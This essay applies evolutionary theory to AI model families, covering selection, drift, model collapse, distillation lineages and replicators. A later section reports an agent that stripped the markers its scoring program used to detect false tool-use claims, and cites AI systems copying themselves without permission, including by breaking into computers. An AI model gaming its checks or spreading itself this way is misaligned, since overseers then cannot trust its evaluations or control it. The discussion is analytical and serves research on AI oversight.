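The division between parts matters because it limits competition inside the whole. A skin cell that multiplies out of control may become a cancer, but it normally leaves no descendants after the animal dies, so animals that suppress such cells do better in the long run. The parts of a training cycle are not limited in this way. A dataset or piece of software can spread to other developers while the family that first used it dies out, and its success would then be little evidence of whether the family's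 cycle was fit.

Low scores don't rule out selection, since even herds may differ in how often they split. But they make it harder to credit an improvement to the whole cycle when one of its parts may have spread independently.

### Splitting change with the Price equation

If a trait becomes more common among models, we can ask how much of the change came from some families leaving more successors and how much came from successors differing from their parents. The geneticist George Price published an equation for this in 1970:

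Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the value of a trait in a parent, w is the number of successors that parent leaves, and Δz is the average difference between its successors and itself. A bar marks an average over the parents. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more successors. E is also an average over the parents, and in the second term each parent's Δz is weighted by its number of successors. Biologists usually call the first term selection and the second transmission.

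Suppose three families of models differ in how many emoji they use per answer, and their developers all decide to raise that number by 0.3 in every successor.

| Family | Emoji per answer | Successors | Emoji per answer in each successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 3 | 1.1 |

The parents average 0.5 emoji and two successors each. Family A is 0.3 below the average for emoji and one below for successors, and the product of these differences is 0.3. Family B is at both averages, so its product is zero. Family C is above both averages by the same amounts that A is below them, so its product is also 0.3. The covariance is the average of the three products, which is 0.6 divided by three, or 0.2. Dividing this by the average of two successors gives a selection term of 0.1.

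The transmission term is 0.3, because every successor gains that amount. The two terms add up to a predicted rise of 0.4. Counting directly gives the same rise, since the six successors have 5.4 emoji between them, an average of 0.9, up from 0.5.

Selection therefore contributed a quarter of the change. If the developers had left the trait alone, selection would still have spread emoji from 0.5 to 0.6. If the families had left equal numbers of successors, the developers' changes would have spread emoji from 0.5 to 0.8.

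The split between selection and transmission depends on the level at which we apply the equation. Suppose each developer reached the 0.3 rise by training three candidate models, with rises of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and releasing the last because testers liked it best. The candidates rose by 0.13 on average, and choosing between them added the other 0.17. If we compare families, the whole 0.3 counts as transmission. Someone inside the laboratories would attribute 0.17 of it to selection between candidates. Both descriptions are correct, but only the original 0.1 from selection between families is evidence that some families' cycles out-reproduced others.

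The equation also measures change without identifying its cause. It would give the same 0.1 if Family C had left three successors because it was cheap, and they had inherited its emoji use incidentally. Attributing the trait's spread to selection for emoji requires evidence that emoji use helped produce the extra successors, for example by attracting users.

### What deliberate design does to selection

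Developers do some of what natural selection does when they choose which variants continue, much as a pigeon breeder chooses which birds mate. The transmission term can be so large because developers can also change a trait in every successor at once, whereas a breeder cannot simply give every chick longer tail feathers.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compared how quickly populations adapt with and without this kind of help. Their model works like a plant whose seeds sprout either early or late. In some years only the early seedlings survive, and in the others only the late ones do. A lineage with only one kind of seed dies out sooner or later, and the best long-term strategy is to match the share of early seeds, f, to the probability of an early year, p. Any other share costs the lineage, on average, this much growth in each generation:

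R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Lo and Zhao then change the climate so that p rises from 0.4 to 0.6. By this formula, lineages that still produce 40% early seeds now lose 0.081 per generation, so a lineage that already produces 60% gains on them by about 8% a generation. But only one plant in 10,000 belongs to that lineage at the start.

When lineages cannot change their behaviour, the population's behaviour changes only as this rare lineage multiplies. At 8% a generation, it needs about 114 generations to become as numerous as the rest. In the second version, which Lo and Zhao call Lamarckian, the other lineages also learn. In each generation they close a tenth of the gap between their behaviour and the best one, and pass the improvement on. In the third, they also try a new variant in each generation before learning, and this variant closes a random share of the gap, up to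 half.

Lo and Zhao simulated each version 200,000 times and recorded how long the population took to eliminate 99% of its loss.

| How the population adapts | Average generations needed |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning | 22 |
| Selection, learning and one trial variant per generation | 6.2 |

Most of the gap between 145 and 22 comes from the early period, when the best lineage is still rare. Once adaptation is well under way, the Lamarckian population improves only about 30% faster than the one that relies on selection. Learning also weakens selection. As the other lineages become more like the best one, it loses its growth advantage, and the selection term of the Price equation shrinks towards zero. If developers quickly copy each other's improvements, we should expect little selection between families on the traits they copy, even if those traits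 matter a great deal to users.

The numbers assume that lineages are so large that chance differences between individual plants cancel out, and that learning always moves lineages towards the best behaviour. These assumptions fit AI companies poorly. The goblins in ChatGPT show that training can also push a model towards behaviour nobody intended.

Lo and Zhao also consider a developer who aims at the wrong target. The lineages then settle on the wrong behaviour, and trying more variants only gets them there faster. Selection can still correct this, because a lineage with the right behaviour grows faster, but the correction is slow if the error is small. For example, if learning aims at 55% early seeds instead of 60%, the right lineage gains only about 0.5% a generation. Starting from one plant in 10,000, it would need roughly 1,800 generations to become as common as the others. OpenAI took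 about eight years to go from the first GPT to GPT-6, so selection between families is unlikely to correct a small, shared mistake in how developers judge their models.

### Drift and model collapse

A trait can also spread or disappear by chance. Biologists call this genetic drift, and AI researchers have seen a very similar effect when training models on the output of earlier models.

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each new version of a small language model on text its predecessor had written. When asked to continue a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare content disappeared first, and the models' output gradually drifted away from the original data. The researchers called this model collapse, and many people took it as a forecast of AI's future as machine-written text filled the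 web.

Later work made the forecast less alarming. The collapse was worst when each generation learned only from the previous one's output, which developers have no reason to do. Even in the original study, models degraded only slightly when 10% of the original data was kept. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not collapse when each generation's output was added to the existing data instead of replacing it, although the share of real data had fallen to a tenth after ten generations. However, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can prevent larger training sets from closing the performance gap with models trained only on real data.

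Gilestro treats the problem as drift and calculates how much real data is needed to hold it back. His basic model represents an AI's knowledge as a list of items, each with a probability. To make the next model, he pools n samples from the parent with m from the real data, and the frequencies in the pool become the child's probabilities. Diversity, H, is the chance that two items drawn at random are different. Without real data, H is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n in each generation, so a lineage that draws 200 samples each time loses half its diversity in about 138 generations.

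Real samples restore some of what drift removes. To see where the balance lies, consider every possible pair of draws from the pool, of which there are (n + m)². Two separate samples from the parent differ with probability H. Once the lineage has settled, a pair of separate samples that includes at least one real one differs with probability H*, the diversity of the real data. A sample paired with itself never differs. Diversity stops changing when the child's H equals the parent's, which happens at

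H = H* × m(2n + m − 1)/(n + 2nm + m²)

With 200 inherited samples and 10 real ones, the numerator is 10 × 409 = 4,090 and the denominator is 200 + 4,000 + 100 = 4,300, so the lineage keeps about 95% of the diversity of the real data. The other rows use the same formula.

| Inherited samples | Real samples | Real share of the pool | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 4.8% | 95.1% |
| 2,000,000 | 10 | 0.0005% | 95.2% |
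| 2,000 | 100 | 4.8% | 99.5% |

Between the first two rows, the real share falls almost ten-thousandfold but diversity hardly changes. Between the first and third, the share stays the same and diversity rises. Diversity therefore depends on the number of real samples rather than their share. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from losing too much genetic diversity, whatever its size.

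Ten samples would still be far too few for a real model, because overall diversity depends mostly on common items. An item with probability p has only a 1 − e^(−mp) chance of appearing among m real samples. If one web page in ten million is in a particular minority language, a developer who adds ten million real pages has a 63% chance of including at least one, and needs about 30 million for a 95% chance. Even then, the next model might not retain the language.

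Trained networks follow the rule only approximately. Gilestro trained an image generator on handwritten digits, then trained each new copy on the digits drawn by the last. Within 15 generations, the output fell from 30 kinds of digit to one. Adding about 10% real digits kept all 30, although his basic model needed only about 5% to preserve most of its diversity. This kind of network favours common images more than simple copying does, so it loses rare ones faster. Gilestro also cites a study of language models in which about 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest was trained on twenty times as much data as the smallest.

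In this model the individuals are training samples, so drift happens within one lineage. This drift can explain why a family's models become blander or forget rare facts even if families don't compete. An observer who saw the same change in several families might wrongly conclude that users or developers had selected for blandness.

### A handful of families

Drift also happens between families, and it is strongest in small populations. Only a few companies train models at the frontier, perhaps a dozen, counting generously. If there were five families and each new one descended from an existing one chosen at random, they would lose a fifth of their diversity per generation and about half after three. This follows from the formula for diversity without real data, with n as the number of families. Observers might see the industry converge on one style of model by chance and look for an advantage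 to explain it.

Real advantages would also be hard to detect. Suppose one of the five families leaves 10% more successors on average than each of the others. By the geneticist Motoo Kimura's standard approximation, its chance of eventually becoming the ancestor of every later family rises from 20% to just under 30%, so its line would still usually die out.

The invented emoji families have the same weakness. If chance alone decided which of the three left one, two and three successors, ranking them by number of emoji would still give the same order as ranking them by number of successors one time in six. A researcher who compared 100 unrelated traits across the three families would expect about 17 to match the order of successors, and could write a plausible story of selection for each one.

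Frontier developers also copy each other, hire each other's staff and train on some of the same text. Their model families are therefore not independent cases, so even a dozen may provide less evidence than their number suggests.

Open models offer a much larger population. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than three million by 2026. Gilestro notes that most models in such public collections derive from a few foundation models by further training, distillation or merging. Some models leave many descendants and others none, so a researcher could test whether a trait measured at a model's release predicts how many later models are built from it. A stronger test would be to release several versions that differ only in that trait, under equally obscure names, and count their descendants. But most of these public models reuse a pretrained base, so selection among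 them would act mainly on post-training cycles. Clear evidence of such selection would not show that data collection and pretraining evolve in the same way.

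## Deciding what belongs to the cycle and who starts the next one

If post-training methods can spread from one open model to another while the pretrained base stays the same, the training cycle may be several linked cycles. Kim Sterelny, who had raised the Elvis Presley problem, made a similar objection about organisms in 1996 with Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison. They argued that a developmental system may consist of separate lineages that happen to evolve together. For example, aphids and their *Buchnera* bacteria have separate genes and ancestors. A biologist who traces how both lineages change and affect each other seems to have explained everything without mentioning a larger unit containing both. Sterelny and his colleagues preferred to keep replicators and recognise more kinds of them.

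Griffiths and Gray replied in 1997 that many organisms contain parts that once had their own history, so separate ancestry can't show that the parts are separate now. They asked instead whether two linked cycles could still evolve separately, which we can call the decoupling test. If either cycle can lose the other or change partners and still leave descendants, they are two lineages in a partnership. Otherwise, they are one life cycle with two ancestries.

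### From mitochondria to slime moulds

The clearest case of a merger is between the cell and its mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that lived independently more than a billion years ago and now supply most of the cell's usable energy. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes, and the cell's nucleus holds the genes for nearly all the proteins they need. Mitochondria cannot reproduce outside a cell, and human cells cannot do without them for long. Even this merger is slightly incomplete. In most flowering plants, mitochondria reach the next generation only through seeds, and some mitochondria have mutations that stop the plant from making pollen. A plant without pollen may set more seed, which helps the mitochondria but harms the genes that travel in pollen.

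A lichen is a fungus living with an alga or with photosynthetic bacteria. Some lichens shed powdery grains containing both partners, so the partnership reproduces as a unit. In others, the fungus releases spores without its partner, and each young fungus has to find a new one. Some of the algae also live freely on bark or rock. The test therefore gives different results for different lichens.

Bullhorn acacias in Central America shelter ants in their hollow thorns and feed them nectar and protein-rich growths on the leaves. The ants attack animals that eat the tree. Both partners usually do badly apart, but they reproduce separately. The tree makes seeds, and the ants produce young queens that must each fly off and find a tree. One ant species takes the food and shelter without defending the acacia, so an ant lineage can prosper at the tree's expense.

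In cellular slime moulds, the partners are cells of the same kind. They live separately in the soil until food runs out, when up to about 100,000 of them crawl together and build a stalk topped with spores. Roughly a fifth of the cells die in the stalk. If all the cells belong to one clone, copies of the dead cells' genes survive in the spores. But different strains can join the same stalk, and some form more than their share of the spores. The cells depend on each other for about a day and then separate again.

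These cases differ by degree, and the test doesn't set a point where a close partnership becomes a single life cycle. It can still show whether something around a model is more like a mitochondrion, which is part of its host cell's life cycle, or an ant, which has its own.

### What surrounds a model

The table gives rough answers to both halves of the test for six kinds of partner.

| Partner | Could the family continue without it? | Could it continue without the family? |
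|---|---|---|
| Developer | Only if others have the weights or can rebuild the model | Yes |
| Data workers | Yes, with other workers or more automated methods | Yes |
| Users | Usually, though Composer's live updates would stop | Yes |
| Chip suppliers | Yes, if another supplier has suitable chips | Yes |
| Public web | Yes for further training of existing weights, but a new pretraining run needs a comparable body of text | Yes, though models change it |
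| Other families' models | Usually | Yes |

Developers can outlive their model families, as Google did when it moved from PaLM to Gemini in 2023. Whether a family can outlive its developer depends largely on who has the weights. Cursor could build Composer on Kimi K2.5 because Moonshot had released the weights, and other companies could keep using them if Moonshot closed. If Anthropic closed, Claude would probably end unless someone acquired its weights.

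A model family is easier to separate from its staff than from its company. Dario Amodei, who led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, left with several colleagues and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. The GPT family continued without them, and the knowledge they took helped to start Claude.

Data workers write example answers, compare outputs and label harmful text. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that a contractor called Sama had employed people in Kenya to label descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. The workers' labels may have lasted in OpenAI's systems much longer than the contract did, so a model family can still depend on people's work after they have left.

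Users have some power over which models stay in service. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but brought it back for paying customers within days because so many people objected. It withdrew the model again in February 2026. Both the users and the GPT family could continue without GPT-4o.

Chip makers and developers adapt to each other, much as ants and acacias do. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had slowed data transfer between these chips to meet US export rules, and DeepSeek designed its training to work around the limit. But Nvidia sold graphics chips for about two decades before the first GPT model, and Anthropic trains Claude on chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia.

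The web can do without any model family, as it did for decades, but models can reduce the supply of new human text. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's launch, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT. A family could therefore damage a source it needs for its next pretraining run.

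No partner in the table is as closely bound to a family as a mitochondrion is to its cell. A closed family may depend completely on its developer, but the developer can drop the family and start another.

### Models with two parents

Other families' models are the hardest partners to classify, because their influence can end up in the weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before answering. The release contained eight models, and DeepSeek had pretrained the base model for only two of them.

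| Models in the release | Base model | How DeepSeek trained them to reason |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero and R1, 671 billion weights | DeepSeek's own V3 | Mainly reinforcement learning |
| Four distilled models, 1.5 to 32 billion weights | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | About 800,000 examples produced with R1 |
| Two distilled models, 8 and 70 billion weights | Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | The same examples |

DeepSeek's experiments show how much R1 contributed to the models distilled from it. The 32-billion-weight Qwen base scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, after reinforcement learning without R1's examples. The distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%, fairly close to R1's own 79.8%. But the smallest distilled model scored only 28.9% after training on the same examples, so the base model also mattered a great deal.

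Since a cycle can have more than one parent, each distilled model belongs to both DeepSeek's lineage and that of Qwen or Llama. Which lineage to examine depends on the trait. The model's general knowledge came mostly from Alibaba's or Meta's pretraining, and much of its way of reasoning came from R1. If a family tree can show only one parent, Qwen or Llama is the better choice, because it was already a working model before DeepSeek trained it further, and R1's examples alone could not have turned random weights into a capable model.

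The Qwen and R1 lines stayed separate after DeepSeek first combined them. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, and DeepSeek updated R1 in May. DeepSeek then combined the two lines again by using the updated R1 to train an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Some lichens reproduce in a similar way, with the fungus having to find a new alga in each generation.

A distilled model can also have descendants. In February 2025 a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, released DeepScaleR, which it made by training the smallest distilled model further with reinforcement learning. This raised the model's AIME score from about 29% to 43%. DeepScaleR's weights came from Alibaba through DeepSeek, so both companies' contributions passed to another generation under a third name.

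So a model family doesn't correspond neatly to one training cycle. The R1 name covers models pretrained by three companies, and several families can share a single Qwen base. All eight R1 models share only DeepSeek's post-training work. Someone studying how DeepSeek's whole training cycle evolves should count R1-Zero and R1 and leave out the other six, but someone studying its reasoning methods should include them.

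Even R1's base model, V3, has outside influences. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages used to pretrain it included many answers written by OpenAI's models. These answers probably made a smaller difference than deliberate distillation would have, but they mean that a model can have more than one parent even if its developer pretrained it.

### The decision to build another model

Of these partners, only the developer normally decides to make another model, so it matters whether that decision is part of the cycle.

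A lineage can have a life cycle even if it needs people to reproduce. Maize can barely reproduce without farmers because its kernels stay on the cob inside the husk, so its life cycle now includes harvesting and sowing. Similarly, the decision to build a successor can count as an event in the training cycle because it recurs in every generation. The company remains a resource that can outlast the model family, as the sun can outlast a eucalyptus lineage.

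Showing that one training cycle causes the next is harder. A eucalyptus must set seed to have seedlings, but a model can fail completely and still have a successor, because the company has money and staff that do not depend on it. OpenAI can go on making GPT models after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. A successful model helps pay for the next one, and its users may provide training data. But a rich company would often have built another model anyway, so the earlier model mostly affects what its successor is like and how soon it arrives. The link is much stronger for a small company with one product, because a failed model could end the family.

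#### Claude's work on Claude

Models are also taking over some of the work of building their successors. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so they need independent confirmation. The company has found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI.

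A large share of the code and a modest gain in pace are compatible. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall pace rises by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose programming takes 40% of the time needed to build a model. Even if AI made programming instantaneous, the other 60% would take as long as before, so the overall pace would rise by a factor of only 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Doubling the pace would require speeding up at least half of the work. The 40% is only an illustration, and the calculation leaves out extra work that AI makes possible, such as experiments nobody would otherwise have run.

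Under the decoupling test, Claude's code is best classed as a resource that one generation leaves to the next, because Anthropic could probably still build a Claude without Claude's help. Anthropic did so for several generations before 2025, though its engineers would now have to take back a great deal of work. The code can shape the successor without deciding whether there will be one, and neither percentage measures who makes that decision.

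### When a product becomes part of what reproduces

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) describes how something a lineage makes could become part of the thing that reproduces. Biologists use the term "major transition" for a change in which entities that used to reproduce separately become parts of a new individual, as the ancestors of mitochondria did. Most work on these transitions concerns mergers between existing lineages. Rainey uses "autogenic" for the case where the new part originates inside the lineage.

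His best example of a new lineage from within is transmissible cancer. One such cancer began as a dog's own cells and now passes from dog to dog, evolving as a separate population. It escaped from its host instead of becoming part of how dogs reproduce. In experiments with microbes, by contrast, mutant cells that exploited a simple group could, in the right conditions, start new groups.

Rainey considers three ways humans and AI might become a new evolutionary individual. In the first, AI systems last and improve without reproducing, and they change the conditions under which people live and evolve. He puts today's language models in this group and describes them as having "persistence without descent". In the second, AI systems reproduce on their own and form partnerships with people. In the third, each child receives an AI system derived from those the parents used, so the human and the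 AI pass on their partnership together. Only the last two could produce lineages of human–AI pairs.

Rainey's description of today's models conflicts with treating each pretraining run as a new generation. It fits Composer's live updates much better than it fits OLMo 3, which started from new weights but inherited much else. Rainey is asking whether AI systems reproduce independently, so he has less reason to treat a developer's new model as offspring.

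Rainey's remarks on businesses come closer to the training cycle. Companies vary and compete, but they don't usually reproduce. He suggests that this could change if a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system that others could copy. The copy could recruit new people and produce another company much like the first. Company and model might then reproduce as a unit, and it would make little sense to ask which had started the next cycle. Anthropic's founding was similar in that people left one company and started another of the same kind, but they carried the knowledge themselves and set out to do some things differently.

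Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg explored a merger between humans and AI in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2025. As Rainey summarises their argument, lasting AI systems can act as scaffolds, outside structures that make selection more likely to act on people and AI together. They also drew a warning from the origin of complex cells, in which one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes. Rainey adds that humans could become the mitochondria even though they made the AI. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) emphasises that Rainey's paper does not predict such a merger.

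### Whether models are still bred tools

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more worried about AI lineages that escape human control. Szathmáry co-wrote the book that established the study of major transitions in evolution. The paper defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In its "breeder" scenarios, people choose the standard of success and control reproduction, while in its "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three recommend keeping the reproduction of AI systems under absolute, centralised human control.

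The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks AI models are still tools that people breed. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* measures domestication by control over reproduction. By that measure, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most roam unsupervised. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applies the same reasoning to the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which a coding agent writes a modified version of itself. The agents raised their score on one software test from 20% to 50%. But people had chosen the tests that determined which agents left offspring, so Boudry counts this as breeding.

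The agents do write their successors, unlike the models in most training cycles, but the researchers supplied the program that runs the loop. Only the software around the language model evolved, while the model's weights stayed the same. The experiment is therefore an example of a small cycle using a model as a persistent resource, and it provides little evidence about whether a whole training cycle can start another.

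Müller and his co-authors object that copying and modifying open models is cheap, and that many people with different aims now select among them. Boudry replies that most domestication happened this way. Medieval farmers developed crop varieties without a central plan, and many breeders with different goals may be less likely to converge on a dangerous type. This is a good answer to the claim that scattered breeding is the same as blind selection, but it doesn't show that scattered breeders can keep control of what they breed. Boudry himself expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them.

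Testing is a harder problem for Boudry. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeders can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare disasters. A breeder who tests a model a million times without a failure can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 3,000 failures. Agents can also tamper with the test. When researchers rewarded agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine for making fewer false claims about their use of tools, one agent removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect such claims.

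A breeder who is fooled by a test can still choose which variant to continue, but the lineage may not have the traits the breeder thinks it has. Humans who decide whether to start the next cycle therefore only partly control what it inherits.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by breaking into other computers. The experiments show that models can spread without a developer's permission, which matters for safety, but not that they can start new training cycles, since copying weights does not begin a new generation. A copy that also trained itself on new data would be a closer parallel to Composer's updates, though no company would decide when to continue.

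Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), an outside assessment of the evolvable AI paper, finds that paper's general analysis sound but does not accept current trends as evidence of a major transition. AI systems are growing more complex and working in teams, but similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

Breeding and wild reproduction are also hard to tell apart without agreed measurements. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for a reproducible way to judge when a system is evolvable enough to need controls. For training cycles, a developer could begin by recording who approved each run, which model proposed it, and whether it could have gone ahead without a person's approval. If runs routinely went ahead without that approval and led to further runs, the training cycle would be starting the next one itself, much as a eucalyptus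 does.

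## Comparing the cycle with copied weights, datasets and recipes

A training cycle could reliably start the next one and still be a poor choice of unit if something smaller explained the same facts more simply. Copied files are the obvious alternative, because developers keep weights, datasets, code and written instructions as files and copy them far more often than they repeat a whole cycle.

### Why files make good replicators

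Dawkins's criteria for replicators were that they last, multiply and keep their structure when copied. Genes do this well, as a human child has only about 70 new mutations in about six billion letters of DNA. Files do it better, since anyone can download the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 model without changing a single weight. They can check the copy with a checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file that would almost certainly differ if one digit had changed.

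Repeating a training run is much less exact than copying a file. When the OLMo 3 team ran midtraining twice on the same data with different random seeds, the two models scored differently in mathematics. Someone who favours replicators can argue that a training run is as temporary as an animal's body, and that only the files last long enough, and are copied with few enough errors, for selection to build on them.

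The files, whether weights, text or code, can also take an indefinitely large range of forms. *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) cites a claim by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry that evolution can keep producing new things only if its replicators can vary this much.

A downloaded set of weights easily meets Godfrey-Smith's definition of a replicate, even though weights can't copy themselves. He calls Y a replicate of X if the two are similar in the relevant respects and X helped to produce Y in a way responsible for the similarity. The geneticist Richard Lewontin complained that genes can't copy themselves either, because they depend on a complex machinery of proteins to make new ones. Godfrey-Smith agrees about the machinery but doesn't think it matters. A page on a photocopier does none of the copying, yet the copy has the words it has because the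 original had them.

Exact copying is only a limited advantage, though. Perfect copies do not vary, so new variants have to come from further training, merging or editing. Many people who run open models on their own computers also use compressed versions, which round each weight to fewer digits and can behave slightly differently from the original. Behaviour also depends on more than the weights. The students, for example, preferred wolves only after certain system prompts.

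### Penguin burrows and garbage cans

Organisms inherit more than genes, and models inherit more than weights, so a replicator theory needs a rule for which other inherited things count as replicators. Sterelny, Smith and Dickison, who had objected that a developmental system may be a bundle of separate lineages, proposed one in their account of the "extended replicator". They agreed with Griffiths and Gray that genes do not control development and that some things other than genes are replicators. But they counted a resource as a replicator only if it has its form because it makes offspring resemble their parents.

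A penguin's burrow qualifies. Some penguins dig burrows that shelter their chicks, and the surviving chicks grow up to dig burrows of the same kind. Present burrows therefore have their shape partly because earlier burrows helped to rear the penguins that dug the present ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other cases that fit, including songs that young birds learn and microbes that live inside a host, such as *Buchnera* in aphids.

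Town possums may depend on garbage cans for food as much as penguin chicks depend on their burrows. But the cans do not qualify, because manufacturers design them to hold rubbish and they would have the same shape without possums.

To apply the rule to AI, we need a way to say what a designed thing is for. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) suggest one in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, while arguing about a different question. On their view, a new use changes what a thing is for only if the makers then adapt the thing to that use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers added colours and moulds once children were playing with it. WD-40 is a product for displacing water, and many people use it as a lubricant, but its maker seems to have left the basic formula largely alone, so on this view it is still a water displacer.

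By the same reasoning, a public resource that a developer only uses is like a garbage can. If the developer keeps revising it so that each new model will have the traits of the last, it becomes more like a burrow. The table applies this distinction to five resources, including reward models, which developers train to score another model's answers.

| Resource | Does it qualify? | Why |
|---|---|---|
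| Weights | Yes, if the next model starts from them | Developers store base models so that later models will have the same abilities. A successor trained from random weights doesn't use them |
| Pretraining data | Raw web pages do not, but a chosen mix can | People wrote the pages for other readers. A developer may keep a mix because the last model learned well from it |
| Reward models | Yes, for traits the developer means to keep | A developer can reuse one to hold behaviour steady from one model to the next |
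| Training code | The family's own code and settings do, but general software does not | Ai2 kept its tokenizer from OLMo 2 to OLMo 3. Programmers write general libraries for anyone who trains models |
| Written specifications | Yes, for traits they preserve | Anthropic's constitution describes the character it wants Claude to have |

Specifications are a harder case than the table suggests, because developers often want the next model to differ from the last. OpenAI planned its precautions against sycophancy to make later models unlike the GPT-4o of April 2025. At first, such a precaution cannot owe its form to making successors resemble their predecessors. It starts to meet that condition if it works and OpenAI keeps it so that later models stay balanced. Biologists rarely face this problem, because penguins, for example, don't dig burrows to make their offspring different from themselves.

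Reward models raise a problem for the rule itself. If OpenAI was still using its Nerdy reward when it trained GPT-5.5, the reward passed on a habit of mentioning goblins as well as playfulness. But under the extended replicator account, it would be a replicator only for playfulness, because nobody shaped it to preserve the goblins.

Godfrey-Smith argues that the rule is too strong, for reasons that apply here. A gene that makes no difference to fitness still gets copied, so it ought to count as a replicator even if selection never favoured it. He adds that the rule may lead to a regress. The machinery organisms use to copy genes must have evolved from haphazard copying. If replicators need a history of selection, and selection needs replicators, neither could have come first. Sterelny replies that early evolution happened without replicators.

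Under Godfrey-Smith's looser definition, the reward is a replicator if OpenAI copied it, and it could transmit goblins as well as playfulness. The drawback is that garbage cans may count too, if manufacturers copy new cans from old ones. Anyone who uses the looser definition for AI therefore has to specify which lineage the copies belong to. A web page that thousands of sites have copied is a replicator, but that doesn't make it part of any model family.

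### Translating one account into the other

In their 1997 reply, Griffiths and Gray argued that the two accounts largely translate into each other. One biologist might call a burrow a replicator, and another might call it a resource in a cycle of digging, nesting and hatching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the extended replicator and Dawkins's own theory, which would describe the same case in terms of genes for burrowing. Griffiths and Gray thought one real difference remained, over relationships to persistent resources, such as a hermit crab's relationship to fossil shells. They also thought the two accounts would lead researchers to study different things.

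The translation mostly works for AI. OLMo 3 took its tokenizer from OLMo 2 and used example answers from Tülu 3. An advocate of replicators would say that copies of these files reached another generation, while an advocate of the cycle would say that later runs of the cycle reused them. The translation can also cover a change in the order of the steps, if the recipe that sets the order counts as another replicator.

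Relationships to persistent resources are harder to translate. Suppose two developers collect news articles with identical software, but the publishers admit one developer's crawler, because that developer pays them, and block the other's. The two model families then learn from different text in every generation, although their files are the same. The cuckoos that had one imprinting mechanism but different hosts were in the same position. A rival who copied the contract with the publishers would still be blocked, because the permission belongs to the developer who signed it. An advocate of replicators might point out that the contract is a document like any other, but copying it does not transfer the relationship, which is what recurs.

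I suspect such cases are less common in AI than in biology. Developers write down their sources and filters, and they can save the data they collect, whereas a crab cannot save a copy of a shell. Once Ai2 had stored the March 2023 version of Wikipedia, it could train later models on that version whatever happened to the site. The disagreement over persistent resources therefore applies only to things a developer cannot store, such as a publisher's continuing permission or users' willingness to share new conversations.

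The two approaches differ more clearly in the research they lead to. Someone looking for replicators would trace copied files through a family and measure how far each has spread to other developers. Someone studying the cycle would rerun a stage with one ingredient changed to find out which combination of ingredients produces a trait. In the OLMo family, the first researcher might find that no learning rate is inherited, while the second might find that each generation repeats the search for one.

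### The spread of an open model

Some questions are much simpler to answer with replicators. When a company releases a model's weights, other people copy them, fine-tune them (adjust them for their own purposes) and publish the results, which others may adjust again. DeepScaleR was made this way, and neither DeepSeek nor the Berkeley team had to repeat Alibaba's pretraining.

Fine-tuning often leaves most of the inherited weights unchanged. A large model consists mainly of tables of weights, and one table might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 LoRA addition to that table uses two narrow tables with 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers in total, 0.4% as many. Fine-tuning all the weights changes most of them slightly, but the new model usually stays close enough to its parent that comparing the two files reveals the relationship. Two models pretrained from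 different random weights show no such match, even if they behave alike.
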